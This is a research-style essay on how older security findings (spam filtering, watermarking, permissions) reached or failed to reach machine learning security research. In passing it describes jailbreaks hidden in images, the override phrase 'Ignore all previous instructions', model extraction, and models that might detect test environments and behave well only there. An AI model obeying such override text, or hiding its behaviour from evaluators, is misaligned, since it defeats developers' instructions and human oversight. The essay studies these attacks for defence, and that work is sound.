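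The clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. This is weaker evidence of a break with earlier research than it seems, because Toner and Acharya considered only clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI. A cluster on digital watermarks or operating system permissions could not have qualified. Toner and Acharya also list two papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow and colleagues among those that first introduced adversarial examples, a dating that Biggio and Roli dispute.

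*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) used a later version of the same map and found 18 clusters on trustworthy AI, six of them about adversarial attacks. Half of the ten works these clusters cited most were about adversarial examples, the oldest being the paper by Szegedy's group. None of the ten was an early study of spam, worms or watermarks. But one, by Carlini and Wagner, appeared at a leading security conference in 2017, so the newer work was crossing between the fields.

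*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy from security conferences. Of the 1,162 cited papers on attacks or defences, 629 came from AI conferences and journals and 279 from security ones. Most of the rest were preprints or came from other fields. People who write overviews for security conferences evidently read a lot of machine learning research. Zhang did not measure how often machine learning papers cite security research, and the yearly counts begin in 2010, so they don't show how much work from the 1990s is used.

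The newer literature grew quickly and soon became much larger than the older one. Evans (2018), in *Lessons from the Last 3000 Years of Adversarial Examples*, counted 654 papers on the subject in Google Scholar for the first four and a half months of 2018, or about 1,800 a year. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds that the yearly number of papers on AI safety as a whole at three leading machine learning conferences increased more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026. Adversarial robustness was the third most common topic, after interpretability and alignment training.

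Research on attacks against models that use tables of data, such as bank records, is smaller and very scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found 53 papers in 46 journals, conferences and workshops. Of these, 14 were in security publications and 14 in AI publications, so someone who followed only one of these fields would have missed most of the work.

### What security conferences published

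*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, although security researchers had first studied evasion on problems like these. The figures describe what the papers tested, not what they cited, but research at the security conferences clearly had the same main focus as machine learning research, neural networks that process images.

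The review also found a gap between this research and what companies deal with. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems, and 27% never mentioned costs. Studies of spam detection typically assume a single classifier whose decision the spammer sees immediately. At Facebook, a spammer must get past several layers of defence and may never learn which one blocked a message. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that calculating an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern is expensive.

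Researchers often count queries, which can also give a misleading idea of how much work an attack takes. In one contest to evade phishing detectors, two people spent 42 days on the winning entry, while one person spent 12 days on the third-place entry. The winners needed few queries because they used their knowledge of web pages, so a query count would suggest that the most laborious attack took the least work.

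Several employees of companies, including Meta and Norton, helped write the review, and they might be expected to find academic work impractical. But the review lists all 88 papers, so anyone can check its percentages. The review stops at 2021, before language models became a major target, so it doesn't show whether newer research is closer to practice.

### Different names for similar attacks

The two fields that Quiring, Arp and Rieck compared used different terms for nearly everything they shared. The table lists the pairs of terms that Quiring and colleagues identified, and a few others.

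| Older term | Field | Machine learning term | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle attack | Watermarking | Black-box evasion attack | Same formula |
| Watermark estimation | Watermarking | Model extraction, model stealing | Both reconstruct a hidden rule from its answers |
| Watermark detector | Watermarking | Classifier | A detector is a classifier with two classes |
| Media space | Watermarking | Feature space | Both treat an input as a list of numbers |
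| Sensitivity attack | Watermarking | Decision-based attack | Both search for a boundary using yes-or-no answers or labels |
| Mimicry attack | Intrusion detection | Evasion attack | Mimicry is one kind of evasion |
| Hill climbing | Biometrics | Model inversion | Similar search, often for different purposes |
| Confused deputy | Operating systems | Prompt injection | Same misuse of authority, but a different cause |

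In a hill-climbing attack on a face recognition system, the attacker submits an artificial face and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping any that raise the match score. The attacker usually wants to be accepted as someone else, but the final image may also resemble that person. Model inversion uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data, such as a typical face for one of the people it recognises. An attacker who sees only the model's confidence scores can search for that face in much the same way.

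A search for "adversarial examples" would find little from before 2014, because the term dates from Szegedy's paper. It would miss the spam studies of 2004 and 2005 and the watermark attacks of the 1990s, which use other words. A search for "model extraction" would miss work on watermark estimation, even where the calculation is the same.

Large surveys can also miss security research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Neither "security" nor "attack" was a search term. The survey also excluded papers that concerned only one narrow application, which could rule out a study of spam filters even if the search found it. Its final collection of 383 papers still had a distinct group of terms about adversarial attacks, which the survey connects with cybersecurity.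 The grouping is based on which words appear together, so it doesn't show whether the papers cite older security research.

Toney and Probasco searched titles and abstracts for 13 terms, including "safety", "security" and "robustness". They found 322,209 papers, and knew from earlier work that some would be about topics such as detecting whether cyclists wear helmets. In their main cluster on adversarial attacks, the share of papers with at least one of the terms rose from 25% to 57%. A keyword search would have missed the other 43%. Following citations helps find such papers, but only if at least one paper cites another that uses a different vocabulary.

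Words that both fields use can also cause confusion. In cybersecurity, evasion means getting something harmful past a detector. In machine learning, it usually means attacking a trained model to cause any kind of wrong answer. Using a backdoor to get malware past a scanner is therefore evasion in cybersecurity, but machine learning researchers classify it as poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues also found that some papers let a "white-box" attacker see the training data and others didn't. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knew about as much as another's "white-box" attacker.

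### Citations between the fields

No large study appears to have measured how often machine learning papers cite the older work on spam, worms, watermarks and permissions. Researchers have instead measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 95.4% of papers in either field didn't engage with the other. Neither figure measures how separate machine learning and security research are, since Roytburg and Miller treat AI security as related to safety.

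*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) measures how often research on evaluation metrics and research on reward models cite each other, and its method could be adapted to machine learning safety and security. Evaluation metrics score a model's output to measure its quality, while reward models score it to help train the model. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year from each field, collected their references, and searched the titles and abstracts of the cited works for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other.

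Gehrmann also tested whether the separation mattered. A small translation metric from 2022 was right about English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the better of two much larger language models. For Chinese to English, the figures were 59% and 77%, so the older field's tool was better in only one direction. A similar count for watermarking and machine learning would need a long list of telltale words, or it would miss the same papers that a keyword search misses.

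The ten recent papers below all deal with problems that older research had already studied, and their reference lists give some idea of what such a count might find. The papers are not a random sample, and they cover the problems unevenly, with only one paper each on copying models and on permissions.

| Problem | Paper | Older work cited | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Gilmer and colleagues | Early machine learning security, including a spam filter | |
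| Evasion | Carlini and colleagues, on testing defences | Kerckhoffs; Saltzer and Schroeder | |
| Evasion | *Blacklight* | A 2019 system, named as the only earlier defence of its kind | Query monitoring for watermarks |
| Copying models | Juuti and colleagues | One recent comparison with watermarking | The original watermarking papers |
| Poisoning | *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* | Defences from 2004 and 2008 | |
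| Poisoning | Souly and colleagues | No work on poisoning from before 2017 | Studies of worms, spam and network traffic |
| Hidden marks | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Atallah's text watermarks; the 1999 survey by Petitcolas and colleagues | Cox; Hopper |
| Hidden marks | Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach | Codes for tracing leaked copies | |
| Hidden marks | Li and colleagues | Limits on fingerprints from 2005 and 2008 | |
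| Permissions | Costa and colleagues | Denning | Biba; Hardy; Saltzer and Schroeder |

Seven of the ten papers cite older work directly. Juuti and colleagues cite it only indirectly, through Quiring's comparison, and the other two papers show no sign of the closest earlier work. The proportion across the wider literature is probably lower, because several of these papers attract attention for borrowing openly from an older field. A blank in the last column doesn't mean the reference list is complete.

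Some omissions also matter more than others. Leaving out Hardy matters little when the confused deputy is common knowledge, whereas the spam studies contained hints that Souly and colleagues could have used. A reliable estimate would require a random sample of papers and, for each problem in the table, a reader who knows the older field well enough to judge which works were relevant.

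## Why findings fail to pass, and what has helped

A reference list can show that researchers didn't cite an older result, but not why. They may have been asking a different question, never come across the conference where the result appeared, or known the result and judged it useless for neural networks. Each explanation would lead to different kinds of findings getting lost.

### Different starting questions

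Biggio's group wanted to get malicious files past a detector, and Szegedy's group wanted to understand what neural networks had learned. They developed similar attacks but had reason to read different papers. Carlini and colleagues list several motives for studying defences against adversarial examples. One is to stop an attacker, and another is to measure progress in machine learning, because small changes can reduce a classifier that normally beats people to random guessing. Researchers with the second motive have no particular reason to read research on spam filters.

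If findings failed to pass mainly because the two fields had different tasks in mind, they would pass easily once both were thinking about the same task. That happened with text watermarking, where Kirchenbauer and colleagues found and cited Atallah's work, and with prompt injection, which Willison compared to SQL injection when he named it. It didn't happen with poisoning, where Souly and colleagues had attackers in mind from the start and still cited nothing on the subject from before 2017.

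### Separate conferences and rapid growth

Merton cites a study in which especially productive American psychologists were more likely than others to care about the opinions of leading psychologists elsewhere, rather than those of local colleagues. A machine learning researcher may likewise write for reviewers elsewhere and never talk to a watermarking engineer in the same building.

Many of those reviewers are probably new to the field. NeurIPS submissions grew tenfold in less than a decade, to more than 27,000 in 2025, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. That is at least 26% a year. If the number of researchers grew at 26% a year and nobody left, about half would have joined in the past three years. A reviewer who joined in 2022 is unlikely to point out a watermarking paper from 2005.

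In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called the result of such separation "undiscovered public knowledge". Some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, tended to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson found no paper that connected the two findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial later supported him for some patients.

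Query monitoring was in a similar position before 2017. Watermarking papers explained how to recognise someone searching for a detector's boundary, and machine learning papers described attackers who copied models by searching for boundaries. Anyone could have read both. After Quiring and colleagues connected them, the PRADA paper cited the comparison within about a year, as this explanation predicts.

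Separation between the two communities does less to explain what happened with poisoning and adaptive testing, because some people belonged to both. Blaine Nelson co-wrote the spam poisoning study and then a machine learning paper that overlooked it. David Wagner helped break image defences and later helped design language model defences that failed in similar ways.

Rediscovery can also happen within one field. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a prize-winning paper from a 2023 machine learning conference whose main contribution, according to Francesco Orabona, was already eight years old. Orabona is one of Schaeffer's co-authors, so this is not an independent judgement. Both the prize paper and the older work were about optimisation, so different conferences and vocabularies can't fully explain this rediscovery.

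### Ideas that people stop citing

Some results disappear from reference lists because everyone accepts them. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few engineers cite Saltzer and Schroeder when they recommend least privilege.

The words people use can help distinguish an absorbed idea from a forgotten one. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012) examines 1,040 articles containing some form of "evolutionarily stable strategies", a concept that biologists associate with a few publications by John Maynard Smith. A writer who uses the phrase without citing him has probably absorbed the idea. By this test, security researchers absorbed the confused deputy, since David C could call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expect readers to understand. By the same test, machine learning researchers didn't absorb the sensitivity attack from watermarking,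 since they gave similar methods a new name, "decision-based attacks". The test is imperfect because two people may independently choose the same obvious word.

### What conferences reward

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton describes public recognition by qualified peers as the basic reward in science. If machine learning researchers get more recognition for proposing a defence than for showing that one fails, they will forget failed defences and try them again. The repeated use of randomness as a defence fits this prediction. Watermarking researchers had shown by 2009 that attackers could get around a detector that answers randomly near its decision boundary, yet designers of image defences were still relying on randomness in 2018.

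Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the big machine learning conferences have no official place for refutations. They mention a well-known paper on adversarial examples whose critique has received only 2% as many citations. This is a single pair of papers, though, and the critique appeared in a much smaller journal.

Zhang provides broader evidence, from the works that overviews of AI security cite. Among works from security publications there were 2.10 attack papers for every defence paper. For AI publications the ratio was 1.12, and for three leading conferences it was below 1:

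| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR, computer vision | 4.64 |

The preference for defences at general machine learning conferences is therefore slight, and it reverses in computer vision, where adversarial examples first attracted attention. Papers that break defences can also do very well, as when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won a best paper award at ICML in 2018 for breaking defences from another leading conference. Zhang's counts cover only works that someone chose for an overview, and some overviews were about a single kind of attack, so the counts don't include everything that conferences accept.

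Rewards for new defences can also encourage researchers to borrow from older literature, because a defence from another field counts as new if nobody at the conference has seen it. Costa and colleagues turned Denning's labels into a new defence for agents, and Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach turned codes for tracing pirates into a new text watermark.

Reputation affects which version of a result people remember. Merton cites a study of physicists by Stephen Cole, who found that new work spread somewhat faster if its authors were already well known, and that little-known physicists benefited from working in highly rated departments. Szegedy worked at Google, which may have helped his group's paper become better known than the spam studies. But neural networks were also becoming much more useful at the time, and nobody has separated the two effects.

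### Know-how that papers leave out

Breaking a defence requires skills that are hard to learn from a paper, such as recognising that an attack has failed because of a bug.

If missing skill is the obstacle, written advice should help less than working software or practice with an expert. The history of testing fits this fairly well. Carlini and colleagues published detailed guidelines in 2019, but Tramèr and colleagues still found weak tests a year later. AutoAttack, which anyone could run, then improved many results. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, records a 2022 talk in which Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor said that researchers had guidelines but lacked automatic tools for testing and debugging their attacks.

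Some lessons never reach a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had looked better than the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He thought other researchers wouldn't value a paper about this, so he explained it only on Twitter.

Many engineers lack such knowledge too. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers and incident responders didn't have the skills to secure their systems. Another study, with 72 participants, found that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because they prioritised making the product work.

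Missing know-how does much less to explain why findings about hidden marks and permissions failed to reach machine learning researchers. The statistics behind a watermark detector are in textbooks, and Denning published her rules in full.

### Secrecy and legal threats

The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* uses his case to explain Merton's view that every discovery is in principle one that several scientists make independently, so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

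Companies also keep useful results to themselves. Zhang quotes researchers who surveyed model copying and were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Companies may have undisclosed defences against those attacks, so academic researchers may be spending time on problems that a spam or fraud team solved years ago, though outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

The team that broke the music industry's watermarks withdrew its paper in April 2001 because of legal threats and published it that August. A four-month delay can't explain why machine learning researchers overlooked watermarking for more than a decade. The threats may have discouraged other people from starting similar work, but any such effect would have left no record.

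Most of the older work on the four problems was public, so secrecy can't be the main reason people missed it. Secrecy may matter more from now on. Rando and colleagues worry that AI companies increasingly rely on complicated, undisclosed combinations of defences, which protect users in the short term but which outsiders can't test properly.

### Old results that don't apply

Researchers sometimes ignore an old result because it is of no use to them. A spam filter had one training stage, and its owner could retrain it in minutes to test the effect of a suspect message. Rando and colleagues point out that a language model goes through several training stages, and that a later stage can overwrite the effects of poisoned data from an earlier one. A single training run can cost millions of dollars, so few people can train a clean copy for comparison.

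Attackers have also gained abilities that the old threat models left out. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further to remove its safeguards. Including this ability in the older work on evasion would have been pointless, because an attacker who could retrain the classifier could simply make it fail.

Authors who know an old result and consider it useless can say so, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did when they remarked that text has less room for a watermark than images or sound. When a paper doesn't mention the old work, readers can't tell whether its authors rejected it or never saw it. Lack of usefulness doesn't explain why query monitoring was overlooked, because it was useful to machine learning as soon as someone tried it.

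### What the delays cost

There is a good case that all this did little harm. Security researchers were studying attacks on machine learning before most machine learning researchers took an interest, and their 2007 workshop at NIPS led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Much of the later borrowing was quick.

Merton argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention. He would therefore have expected machine learning researchers to rediscover the security findings that didn't reach them. He noted that people had been rediscovering his own idea for centuries, among them Francis Bacon, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

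Searching old literature also takes time. Someone who read five papers a day would need about six years to get through the 11,000 that Vassilev and colleagues counted, and those are only the recent ones. A competent researcher can work out a gradient attack from scratch in far less time. A result is also more convincing when two groups reach it independently, as happened with evasion. One group used PDF files and the other used photographs, so the weakness was unlikely to be peculiar to either.

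The number of years between an old result and a new one exaggerates the cost, because nobody needed a defence for language model agents in 1976. A better upper limit on the delay is

*delay ≤ a − max(p, n)*,

where *p* is the year when the older field published the idea, *n* is the year when the newer field first had the problem, and *a* is the year when someone there applied or reinvented the idea. The true delay is shorter, because adapting an idea takes time even for people who know it.

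| Idea | Published | Needed | Applied | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on simulated attacks | 2004 | 2013 | 2014 | 1 year |
| Monitor sequences of queries | 2005 | 2016 | 2017 | 1 year |
| Track the flow of information | 1976 | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |
| Test against an attacker who knows the design | 1883 | 2014 | 2020 | 6 years |

These estimates are rough because choosing a starting date is partly a matter of judgement. The last row uses 2020, when nearly all designers of image defences at least tried adaptive tests. Poisoning isn't in the table because the older studies never measured whether a fixed number of examples would be enough, so there was no complete answer to reuse.

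The longest delay concerned testing, plausibly because attacks are easier to rediscover than the failures of defences. Running an attack is enough to show that it works, but to learn that a type of defence doesn't work, someone has to build it and someone else has to break it. Researchers who ignore older work will therefore probably rediscover the attacks quickly and then repeat the failed defences.

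Some defences would have failed even if researchers had known the older security literature. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) cites Nicholas Carlini's remark that some 9,000 papers on adversarial images had produced no satisfactory long-term defence. The older literature didn't contain one either, though knowing it would have helped researchers abandon bad ideas sooner.

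### People who work in both fields

Much of the successful borrowing came from people who already knew both literatures. The security researcher Konrad Rieck, for example, co-wrote the comparison of watermarks and classifiers. Experience in both fields does not guarantee success, though, as Wagner's language model defences showed.

Meetings can bring such people together. Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, hosted a workshop on machine learning for computer security in 2013 and a week-long seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022. Biggio, Carlini, Rieck and Pavel Laskov, a co-author of the PDF attacks, organised the seminar. They scheduled a keynote on negative results and put academics in working groups with people from industry, such as David Freeman of Meta and Kevin Roundy of Norton.

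Seminar participants also heard about poor reviewing outside machine learning. Giovanni Apruzzese described a paper of his that leading security conferences had rejected four times. Each time, reviewers complained that it lacked details about its data, although the details were in the appendix.

Apruzzese, Freeman, Roundy and another participant, Fabio Pierazzi, co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which appeared later that year. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft then made that paper's main point one of the eight lessons for testers in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The finding thus went from a mixed group of researchers to a large company's security team in about two years. The seminar may not have been necessary for this, since the authors might have met anyway.

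Microsoft's AI red team is an example of people changing fields. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft set up the AI red team in 2018 as an extension of its existing red teams, and the team first looked for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks. It later added tests for harmful content, and by October 2024 it had examined more than 100 products.

In one test, a Microsoft model that accepts both text and images usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when testers put the instructions inside an image. Biggio and Roli recount a similar trick from 2005, when spammers put their messages into attached images because filters could read only text. Defenders responded with programs that extracted the text, and spammers then added noise to make it unreadable to those programs. Unlike the early spam filters,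 Microsoft's model could read the text in the image, but it had too little safety training on images. If a company adds a separate program to check text in images, the spam history suggests that attackers will try adding noise to evade it.

### Common names and public reports

The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, and in 2021 it added ATLAS, a similar catalogue for machine learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues match their findings to both whenever they can. They call a prompt injection hidden in an e-mail a "cross-prompt injection attack", while others call it "indirect prompt injection", but a shared catalogue entry shows that the two terms mean the same thing. The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues serves a similar purpose by defining terms.

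Microsoft's scheme also covers failures without an attacker. Each record lists the system, the person using it, the steps they took, the weakness and the harm. The person may be an ordinary user who ran into a fault by accident, so safety and security testers can use the same form.

A catalogue makes it easier to find attacks with the same name than related results under different names. Someone who looks up prompt injection will find other prompt injections, but not necessarily Hardy's compiler. The names also keep changing meaning. Biggio and Roli note that some papers call an attack "targeted" if it aims at particular inputs, while others use the word for an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer.

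Software companies also learn from outsiders through vulnerability disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and then publishes. Since 1999, such flaws have been numbered in a public list so that everyone can refer to the same one. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, a protection the watermark team did not have in 2001.

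Reporting vulnerabilities to AI companies has worked when a company could make a specific change. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several OpenAI models through the public interface and warned the companies they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

Publicizing a flaw works less well when the flaw is in how a model reads text. Williams-King and colleagues say that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Their sources are a page about internet memes and a news report, not systematic tests. They also say the phrase worked on ChatGPT for that whole period, although OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. But the weakness was certainly public all that time, and publicity alone didn't get it fixed.

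### Six comparisons with cybersecurity

Some papers compare AI safety with security directly. Williams-King and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, make six comparisons. The table's last column lists a difference that limits each comparison.

| Problem in AI | Counterpart in security | Lesson they draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that overwrites a program's memory | Build a system in which input can't become a command | Users often want a model to follow instructions in a document |
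| Jailbreaks | Software flaws unknown to the defender | Make attacks more expensive relative to defences | A patch can remove a flaw, while training only makes a bad answer less likely |
| Safety training added at the end | Internet routing, designed without authentication | Design for security from the start | Engineers know how to authenticate a route, but not how to specify safe behaviour in full |
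| Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way | Network operators that announce false routes | Check results independently | An address has an owner on record, while a good answer may be a matter of opinion |
| A model that behaves well only in tests | Malware that hides from analysts | Don't treat a test as proof | Someone writes malware to hide, while a model would have to learn to |
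| Failures with catastrophic results | Spacecraft software | Use formal methods, such as mathematical proof | Nobody has a formal definition of harm |

The comparison with memory errors is the most useful. These errors are involved in about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities, and decades of work on protecting C and C++ programs failed to stop them. The lasting remedy was switching to languages that prevent them. Designs like FIDES apply the same strategy by keeping hostile text away from the model that makes decisions.

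The malware comparison gives testers something specific to check. Analysts run suspicious programs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can pause and inspect. Malware checks for signs of one, such as an unusually small hard disk, and does no harm if it finds them. Some ransomware from Russian groups does nothing on a computer with a Cyrillic keyboard. Williams-King and colleagues suggest that a model could similarly check for an internet connection or current news, so a realistic test has to supply such things.

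The spacecraft comparison is mostly about money. NASA reportedly spends $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines, or $75 a line, and gets 0.01 bugs per thousand lines. That is about four bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in ordinary code of that length. These figures show what careful engineering can achieve, but Williams-King and colleagues don't show that formal proofs were responsible for the low bug count.

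Unlike Quiring and colleagues, they didn't test any of their comparisons in an experiment. They predicted that attackers would keep winning until defences became more principled, which has only partly held up. Training against attacks greatly reduced their success rates in several tests in 2026, although strong attackers still got through.

### Where the security analogy misleads

Researchers disagree about how closely machine learning security resembles ordinary software security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the difficulties of securing machine learning as "in many ways not unique to ML", because ordinary software also has erratic bugs and code that is hard to understand. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that people who don't distinguish machine learning security from general IT security can overestimate established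 methods.

Layered defence is an example. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) recounts how early computer security relied on a trusted component being correct, and designers later added layers to limit the damage when something fails. It says this change is still incomplete for AI agents. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) also recommends combining very different checks on a model, but admits that analogies with security have inherent limits.

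Suppose a company puts three filters in a row, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the filters are language models trained on similar text, they may all miss the same attacks, and then 10% still get through. An adaptive attacker will also search for those attacks. A different kind of layer, such as a permission check in ordinary code, is more likely to stop what the filters miss.

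The analogy with security is weakest where there is no outside attacker. A threat model begins with what the attacker wants, and the defender normally knows what to protect, such as a salary file. In alignment research, much of the problem is working out what the system should do. A permission check can stop an agent from sending the salary file to a stranger, but it can't measure the quality of the medical advice it permits.

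Security and safety measures can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that making a model more transparent helps people find its faults but may reveal weaknesses to attackers, and that training against attacks can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow's calculation for ImageNet shows that this loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit unless attacks are common.
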